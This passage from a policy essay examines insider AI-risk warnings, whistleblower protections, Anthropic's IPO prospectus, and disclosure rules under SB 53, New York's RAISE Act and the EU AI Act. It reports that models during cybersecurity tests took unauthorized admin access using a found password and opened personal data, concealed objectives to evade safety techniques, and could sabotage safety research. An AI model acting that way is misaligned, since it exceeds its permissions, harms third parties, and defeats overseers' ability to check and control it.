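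Coxon became more specific a week later, in a question-and-answer session on X. *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, relayed a Business Insider account of the session. Coxon blamed Anthropic for largely starting the latest race to build self-improving AI, and said that OpenAI had dropped projects such as Sora, its video generator, to keep up. He also thought Anthropic's leaders distrusted China and the US government too much to believe that negotiation could work. OpenAI could confirm or deny the claim about Sora, which makes it more useful to an investigator than anything in the original thread. Amodei responded to this sort of criticism in a CNN interview, saying that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology.

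Many people took Coxon more seriously because he had given up money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but Anthropic was reportedly heading for a stock market valuation of close to $2 trillion, so the sacrifice was probably large. That is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote. However, he had only four months to observe the company.

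### Leaving or staying

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Someone in Robinson's job is better placed than a pretraining researcher to know what a system card omits. But a legislator would need to hear what led him to call the culture "broken".

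On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, urged safety-minded staff to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Former employees can speak more freely, but what they know goes out of date within months, and if all the worried employees left, nobody who shared their concerns would see the next model. Hubinger's reply to Coxon carried weight because he still worked at Anthropic. An employee who stays and speaks publicly is probably more useful to outsiders who want information than one who resigns.

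### What protection the law gives

California's SB 53 partly closes the gap in ordinary whistleblower law. It forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against certain employees, or to silence them by contract, when they report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve lawbreaking. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behavior, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

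These employees can take a report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53 leaves out most of a lab's workforce. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and probably people who train models. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press or posts on X. Coxon would probably have been excluded both by job and for speaking publicly. Hubinger has the kind of job the law covers, but he was also addressing the public.

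A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would reach further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would cover employees and contractors in any role who told federal officials, members of Congress or their own managers about a "substantial and specific danger" that the company had failed to address properly. It would also prevent companies from making staff sign these rights away. Under such a law, Coxon could have taken his concerns to a senator while he was still employed, if he had identified a specific danger, but his posts would not have been protected.

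Securities law may also come to matter. In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan notes that each would have to describe its risks, perhaps including existential ones, in a prospectus. Federal law already protects employees who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company has misled investors. An employee who knew that the company had kept an alarming test result out of its prospectus could therefore report the omission as an ordinary securities violation.

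When the law doesn't protect public disclosure, insiders who want to address voters must either take a legal risk or stay vague. But protection also has drawbacks, because an employee who posts the details of a model's hacking ability may help attackers, and a company can't easily undo the damage if the employee has misjudged the risk.

### What a legislator can learn from a resignation

The main complaint against Coxon was that he was too vague. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objected that he named no project that regulators could stop, published no emails and proposed no legislation. She quoted Ian Krietzberg, a reporter at Puck, who thought Coxon was not really a whistleblower because he had revealed nothing new about the companies.

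This is mostly fair. When Frances Haugen left Facebook in 2021, she took thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to regulators, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. Senators could then question the company about its own findings. Coxon gave them nothing comparable, but he may not have had any such evidence. His complaint was that the companies were racing, which is legal and hardly concealed. Forlini herself thought his lack of detail might make it easier for other employees to speak up, since they would not feel they had to prove a case.

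It is harder to know how representative the insiders are. People who resign in protest are bound to be among the most worried, and about 4% of lab employees had signed the July letter by the end of its first day, though many of the others may not have heard of it. According to the LinkedIn figures, Anthropic's staff were five times as likely to sign as Google DeepMind's, although both companies have unreleased models. This suggests that what employees believed when they joined, or what their colleagues believe, matters at least as much as what they have seen. Marks's remark that senior staff are the most concerned would be evidence against this if it were generally true. The labs could find out how representative the insiders are by surveying employees anonymously.

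Insiders can also be badly wrong about the future. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers give a far lower estimate.

Such estimates do not seem to come mainly from access to secret models. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question specified a loss of human control. Most of those researchers did not work at frontier labs, and they answered before the release of ChatGPT. Hubinger is more pessimistic, since his estimate covers only ten years and theirs had no time limit, but outsiders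 reached the same general worry without seeing what he has seen. Insiders have a much clearer advantage on nearer-term questions, such as how much of a lab's research AI already does.

A legislator could learn from Coxon's posts that a well-informed person was worried enough to give up a lot of money, and that some of his senior colleagues shared the worry. This is a good reason to hold a hearing but a poor basis for drafting a law, because the posts don't identify a dangerous model, a failed test or a decision that a rule could have prevented.

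Hubinger's reply was more useful to Congress. A committee could ask Anthropic's executives under oath whether they have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control, and whether they would stop building it if they didn't. The committee would still need the company's internal documents to check their answers.

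## The case that industry warnings are promotion or distraction

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon and Hubinger issued their warnings, and the timing prompted suspicion as well as jokes. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, conceded that AI companies are flawed messengers, open to accusations of marketing, shifting blame and seeking favorable regulation. (Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer and is engaged to an Anthropic employee, takes the warnings seriously anyway.)

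Critics often treat three accusations as one: that talk of AI's dangerous power advertises the product, that it leads governments to write rules favoring the biggest companies, and that it distracts from harms AI is already causing. Different evidence would count against each. The accusations also conflict somewhat, since a company that scares the public into demanding regulation may also scare off customers.

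### Warnings as advertising

The advertising charge is that warnings about AI promote the product by making it sound powerful. Alexander (2026), who thinks the charge is false, summarizes it in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* roughly as the idea that a model clever enough to kill everyone is presumably clever enough to handle a company's invoices. Some statements do work as both a warning and a sales pitch. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, for example, Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough to wield it. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings, so that even the company's opponents end up advertising for it.

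Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, focuses more on Anthropic's reputation than on the power of its models. In June 2026, he discussed how the company had established itself as the ethical AI company in *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou*, a segment of the radio program On the Media. That reputation had won it a place at the launch of the Pope's encyclical on AI, and seemed to be helping it reach a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has called the image a "veneer of safety".

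Some financial analysts agree that the warnings are good for business. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the round of meetings at which a company pitches its shares. If AI is as dangerous as the warnings claim, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. For example, after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do, any large bank had an obvious reason to want access to it.

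The 2022 survey of machine learning researchers suggested that people with nothing to sell are no calmer about AI than people in the industry, which is evidence against the view that the warnings are mainly advertising. Alexander cites a similar 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of power, at 10% or higher. He also points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. Goedecke says in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that researchers have been writing about it since the mid-2000s. Newport, who doubts that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent, thinks the labs' leaders hold something like a religious belief.

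This is a convincing reply to the claim that the companies invented the fear to sell a product, but it is less convincing against the suspicion that they now use the fear for marketing, since a company can exploit a belief its founders sincerely hold.

Many people who want AI companies to prosper also do not welcome the warnings, as one would expect them to if the warnings were promotion. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Hubinger's statement might complicate the share sale. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some investors feared the White House would respond by taking a stake in the company.

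The most defensible version of the charge comes from people who think the danger is real. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders published the "MisAnthropic Statement". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) explains that they object to the gap between the company's safety branding and what they consider a reckless attempt to build AI that improves itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, put the number of signatories at more than 1,000, including Nobel laureates. The signatories accuse Anthropic of advertising its own trustworthiness, which it could do even if all its warnings were true.

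### What Anthropic told investors

In September, the investor and researcher Azeem Azhar proposed a test of whether Anthropic believed its own warnings. If the company was honest, he wrote, the risk had "better appear on their S-1", as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported. The S-1 is the form that an American company files before first selling shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if its main part, the prospectus, contains a false statement about something important or misleads them by omission, and the company is liable even if it made an honest mistake.

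Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

The sentence that attracted the most attention appears in full in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). It says "Concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. Semafor had published a mock version in September, in *How do you price the end of the world?*, in which the company could not guarantee that its products would "not precipitate the collapse of civilization". The mock version was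 blunter than the real sentence because it presented the danger as the company's own view.

Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic warns more specifically that its models increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work from the inside. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". It doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to take administrator control, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

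Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and playing down the danger "quite a lot". His reading and the press reports allow a rough comparison between the filing and what the company's leaders and staff have said elsewhere.

| Subject | Said in public | Told to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 10% to 25% chance (Amodei); over 10% within a decade (Hubinger) | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns about it |
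| Controlling future models | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger) | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures |
| AI that does AI research | It may improve faster than anyone can understand or control (July letter, signed by Amodei) | Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this (Mowshowitz's reading) |
| Slowing down | Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety (Amodei, at the Nasdaq opening bell) | Anthropic will not slow down alone (Mowshowitz's reading) |

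Azhar's test was too easy to pass. Securities law punishes a company much more for leaving out a risk than for exaggerating one, so lawyers tend to include any risk that might matter. The State of AI, a small news site, had also predicted that it would be awkward for Anthropic to underplay the danger while its serving head of alignment science was on record contradicting the company. Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the sentence in the prospectus even if no executive believed it, so its inclusion is weak evidence that any of them did, though leaving it out would have counted heavily against the company.

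The difference in tone is more informative. A company that used warnings of disaster to sell shares would give investors the strongest version, and Anthropic gave them a milder one. That counts against the charge that the warnings are advertising, but it doesn't reflect well on the company's candor. Anthropic need not adopt Hubinger's figure, but if its chief executive really thinks the chance of disaster is at least one in ten, "concerns have been raised" is a strange way to describe that risk to investors.

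The filing's commercial passages are the most useful to a legislator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic planned to tell investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive. If Mowshowitz has read the final version correctly, Anthropic also told them that it must automate AI research to survive. This is better evidence for Coxon's complaint about racing than anything in his posts, because it comes from the company itself, which is legally liable for it. The campaigner Max Tegmark accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting of it to investors as a "competitive advantage".

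Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei after the filing, and Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns* (2026) reported her fear that the company could leave "Americans holding the bag". Even so, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19, the most any company has raised in a first share sale, and the shares closed the day 17% above the offer price. This demand doesn't show that investors think the extinction warnings are false. Someone who believed the warnings would gain nothing by avoiding the shares, since no other investment would survive human extinction either.

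### Warnings as a bid for favorable rules

Economists call it regulatory capture when rules end up serving the industry they should restrain. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting it. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Fortune (2026) reported that he repeated the charge in August 2026. According to Sacks, Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors.

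In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg made the case for open models, which anyone can download and modify. He argued that if only closed models existed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best AI, while start-ups, universities and small businesses missed out. Zuckerberg had a commercial interest of his own. As he acknowledged, Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI.

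Stricter AI rules could plausibly protect large companies from smaller competitors. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra staff and monitoring could create a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI knew about this advantage, having told California's governor a year earlier, while lobbying against state rules, that large firms could absorb compliance costs and that "early-stage teams often cannot".

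In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules for models capable of causing catastrophes, with revenue and spending thresholds meant to cover very large developers (Anthropic, 2026). A company trying to keep out start-ups would instead ask for rules that covered everyone. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires safety frameworks only from companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. When Sacks made his accusation in 2025, Amodei replied that the bill exempted smaller companies and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

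That is a good answer about start-ups but a poor one about open models. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to recall a dangerous model. A company that runs its model on its own computers can comply by switching it off, but a company that has let people download its model can't get the copies back. The rule would therefore burden open models much more, whatever Anthropic's reasons for proposing it. Those reasons could be good, since releasing a dangerous model is worse when the release can't be undone.

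Incumbents can also gain from weak rules. A draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in the fall of 2026 would have overridden a lot of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than a rival bill in Congress in some ways and weaker in others, and was not sure it was better than passing nothing. A company that warns of catastrophe and then proposes to replace strict state laws with a lighter federal one would benefit from a kind of regulatory capture. Sacks doesn't complain about this kind, and instead blames Anthropic for too much state regulation.

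### Warnings as distraction

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whether or not executives believe their warnings, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with what AI already does. She finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as people in both parties were turning against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She also thinks that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation leaves no room to discuss its military use.

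*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Ball, is more concerned with who counts as an expert. Ball was dismayed that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best, and that so few questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. In his view, the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and now believes it. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

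Bender has made a similar argument for years. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models, she, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied that the harms from AI were "real and present" and came from the people and companies deploying it. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. They thought the issue for workers was what employers were doing with AI, and that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence made it harder to see who was responsible.

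Concern about present harms does not seem to have faded as the warnings multiplied, which suggests that the warnings did not distract people. Industry leaders signed a statement on extinction in 2023, but until September 2026 the American backlash was still mostly about present harms. Senator Sanders called for a halt to new data centers in 2025 and a ban on superintelligence in 2026, and apparently saw no conflict between the two. Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi also found that existential warnings did not reduce people's concern about immediate harms. One of Amodei's critics in the Fortune article blamed him for the opposition to data centers, saying he had made people think badly of AI in general. Anthropic expected to list public anger about AI and data centers as a key risk in its prospectus, according to a CNBC report that Gizmodo relayed.

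Anthropic can also answer the charge that its warnings distract from military AI. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The dispute was still in court in October. A company trying to keep attention away from military AI would not have started a public dispute over it, though Anthropic objected to particular uses and not to defense work in general.

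Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story of AI doom is hard to reconcile with his own examples, which include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Neither worked at an AI company. His complaint about deference is stronger. Hubinger knows Anthropic's safety research well from his job, but that doesn't make him an authority on how governments or armies would respond to a dangerous AI, which any estimate of extinction risk also depends on.

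The distraction charge is also more persuasive when applied to how labs test their own models. Khlaaf complains that Anthropic's safety policy has focused on future catastrophes from the start and neglected ordinary chatbot errors, although people have already used Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data. The Opus 4 system card contains much less information about how often the model gives patients bad advice than about weapons or hacking.

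### A warning can serve its speaker and still be true

DuPont, once the world's largest maker of CFCs, resisted regulation of the chemicals for years, then supported international limits in 1986, when it hoped to sell substitutes. The limits suited DuPont, but CFCs were also destroying the ozone layer. Governments did not have to rely on the company for evidence of this, because university chemists had predicted the damage in 1974 and British scientists had measured it over Antarctica by 1985.

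A speaker's motive for making a claim is a reason to give their word less weight, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. If a company would warn of disaster whether or not one was coming, its warning is not evidence for or against the danger. Kimura made a similar point about OpenAI's proposals, which might protect the company from competition and might also be necessary. "Both of those statements can exist at the same time," he said.

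Proving that every executive was insincere would not show that AI is safe. Determining whether it is safe requires evidence from people who do not work for the companies, and they could check some of the claims in Anthropic's prospectus. For example, the organizations whose systems its models broke into can examine their own records. But nobody outside Anthropic can yet check its statement that it may be losing the ability to tell whether its models are aligned.

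## The case for disclosure required by law

Some people want legislators to decide what labs must disclose, so that oversight doesn't depend on a company's goodwill or an employee's conscience. Anthropic published its blackmail test, but OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to speak out, and few of his colleagues are likely to do the same. A legal duty would cover labs that would rather not publish, and it would still apply when a result was embarrassing or a rival was about to release a model.

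AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework", as Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy put it in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. Some have promised to tell governments about dangerous models, but some promises are firmer than others. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to notify the US government if a model needs more than the company's second level of protection. Google DeepMind only "aims to share information" if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, and either company could reword its promise.

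### What other industries kept to themselves

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four ways a company can keep outsiders from learning about risks. It can influence which studies get done, control who sees the results, shape how much people trust those results, or avoid acknowledging a risk at all.

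The tobacco industry is the best-documented case. According to *INDRA* (2026), which presents a search tool for industry archives, cigarette makers began a decades-long denial campaign at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953. Between 1975 and 1988 they held 16 conferences, known as the College of Tobacco Knowledge, to teach spokespeople and allies a common message. Industry lawyers also ran seminars on "caution in writing". The organizers never meant the records to become public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, notes that lawsuits exposed what the companies knew only after devastating harm to public health.

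Unlike cigarette makers, AI labs have repeatedly said that their product may be dangerous. A lab is more likely to avoid running a test whose result it would have to publish than to deny a risk. A law that requires labs to disclose only existing results would not prevent this and might encourage it. Ezell and Bucknall therefore include compulsory experiments among their seven kinds of remedy, along with outside risk assessments and limits on confidentiality.

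In 2024, Kolt and colleagues made an early detailed proposal for reporting by AI labs. They wanted it to alert outsiders to risks, improve the labs' own precautions and give governments enough information to act. Labs might also be less likely to cut corners on safety if outside experts would see their test results. The proposal borrows from aviation, where pilots have long reported near misses as well as crashes, so that others can fix a problem before it kills anyone.

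### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 is the first American law of this kind. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and then convened the experts who wrote the California report. The following account of SB 53 relies mainly on an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which called the bill "very light-touch".

The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that only a handful of companies qualify.

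A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the developer must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside testers and how it manages risks from internal use. The developer can set its own standards, but it must publish and justify any important change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

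Other information goes confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose. An earlier draft of the law would have made these assessments public.

All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models. The law recognizes four kinds:

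- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

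The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Legislators narrowed this definition before passing the bill, and only its deception clause now covers events that harmed nobody. If spies copied the weights of a lab's best model but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, SB 53 would not require the lab to report it. The definition leaves out most of the near misses that Kolt and colleagues wanted labs to report. California decided that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 did not meet the definition.

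The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's sales, so publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting labs to design and disclose their own precautions while public bodies verify what they claim. So far the verification part is much less developed than the trust part. The bill originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

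### New York and the European Union

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish a yearly report. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

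The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of models above that threshold must assess and reduce serious risks, and must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice published in July 2025, though Meta refused to sign. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each model before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the code's deadlines for reporting incidents vary with severity, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signatories must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

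The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53 could be fined many times California's maximum.

| Document | Can the public read it? | Can legislators read it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 safety framework and transparency report | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
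| SB 53 incident report | No | Only if state officials pass it on |
| SB 53 summary of internal-use risks | No | The law gives them no right to it |
| RAISE safety framework | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| RAISE incident report | Not routinely, though the new office will report each year | Not routinely |
| EU model report, under the code | A summary at most | A summary at most |
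| EU serious incident report | No | Not routinely |

The European public is entitled to less information than the Californian public, although European regulators receive more than California's. Companies that follow the code have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. Europeans can still read online how a lab handles catastrophic risks, mainly because California requires labs to publish their frameworks.

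### The computing threshold

Legislators chose computing power as a threshold because a company can estimate it before training starts and models trained with more of it had generally been more capable. But on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with considerably fewer. Better algorithms had compensated for the lower computing power, and some of these models had advanced the frontier.

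Kaplan's figure is comparable with the one in SB 53. The law counts fine-tuning as well as the initial training, according to PolicyRisk, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that Anthropic's number also includes the later stages of training.

SB 53 still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded the threshold and that several Opus models did not. If he is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer, but most of its duties apply only to its frontier models. For an Opus model below the threshold, it would not have to publish a transparency report, tell the state about the risks of internal use or report a critical safety incident. SB 53 only encourages incident reports about such models. Anthropic publishes system cards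 for its Opus models anyway, so readers have lost little, but they again depend on Anthropic to disclose voluntarily.

A lab that never trained a model above the 10^26 threshold would have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue, and its employees would lack the law's whistleblower protection. This could soon happen. According to a Chinese summary of Kaplan's article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without any single training run above that threshold, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

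Suppose a model with dangerous hacking skills takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Nesov estimates that new methods in 2026 roughly tripled what a given amount of computing can achieve. With those methods, an equally dangerous model would take 1 × 10^26 operations, and the law covers only models above that number. Another improvement of the same size would lower the figure to about 3 × 10^25.

Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025) that models behind the frontier might one day be dangerous enough to need another law. They did not anticipate that frontier models would fall below SB 53's threshold within about a year.

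Outsiders could not have noticed, because their estimates of the size of Anthropic's training runs had typically been too high and SB 53 does not require a company to publish the actual figure. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it must consider, among other things, whether anyone besides the developer can verify that a model is covered. The department can only make recommendations, because legislators removed a clause that would have let the attorney general adjust who the law covers. The European Commission can change its own threshold and also designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

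Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June. If efficiency tripled every year, the lower threshold would stay effective for about two years longer. It would also cover more companies, though the revenue test would exempt small ones from the heavier duties.

Measuring capability directly would make more sense, but it is harder to do in advance. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs set voluntary limits using pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objected that this misses what a model learns after that stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit based on loss could therefore stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one. Labs could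 also make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, whereas to lower its capability score, a lab would have to make its product worse or lie.

Kaplan's article also revealed three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. Anthropic's staff were already using the November model, which scored 186.3 on the same index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on sale. No American law required Anthropic to tell the public this. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company makes a model available to someone else. If training the November model took more than 10^26 operations, California should receive a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks of using it internally. Otherwise, Anthropic doesn't have to tell the state about the model.

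### The White House's unpublished rules

The federal government has a framework for testing advanced models, but it has shown the rules only to the companies. Reuters reported on the framework on August 3, 2026, and officials briefed the major labs privately the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety. Before releasing a model, a company can let the government test its hacking abilities for up to 30 days. Participation is officially voluntary, though the administration had already used export controls to restrict access to advanced models.

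Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* cites an Axios report that the framework covers cutting-edge models that could threaten national security, but leaves both conditions vague. It reportedly discourages companies from sharing a model until shortly before release, and bars their staff from using the model once it has been shared. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman pointed out that labs might respond by using earlier, less safe versions internally. Models that anyone can download were exempt at first, but within days the White House was planning to include the most capable of them.

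People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticized the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which is skeptical of strict AI rules, accepted that the government might need to classify its tests, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors stronger rules, called the decision a "dangerous mistake". Both were right, because a hacker learns very little from knowing which models qualify for testing, while an outsider who has seen the rules can spot a flaw in them, as Schulman's objection shows.

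On August 5, the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Agencies can withhold classified material, trade secrets and internal deliberations. The act also doesn't cover the president's closest advisers, so a request is more likely to succeed if an ordinary department holds a copy. Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner also demanded access. Senators should not have to ask for rules that the government has already shown to Meta.

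### Congress's own experts

Even if Congress received all the labs' reports, it would need people who could judge them. It once had an agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in 1974 under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. The office could contradict the executive branch. In 1988, it warned that the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield might well fail catastrophically the first time the country needed it. A new Republican majority cut off the office's funding in 1995, to save about $22 million a year, but did not repeal the law that created it.

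The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has partly filled the gap. It began producing technology assessments in 2002, and in 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has since published several reports on AI. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings, and some members of Congress borrow technologists through fellowships. But the GAO's legal right to see records mostly covers federal agencies, so while it could probably examine the White House framework, it can't demand a lab's test results.

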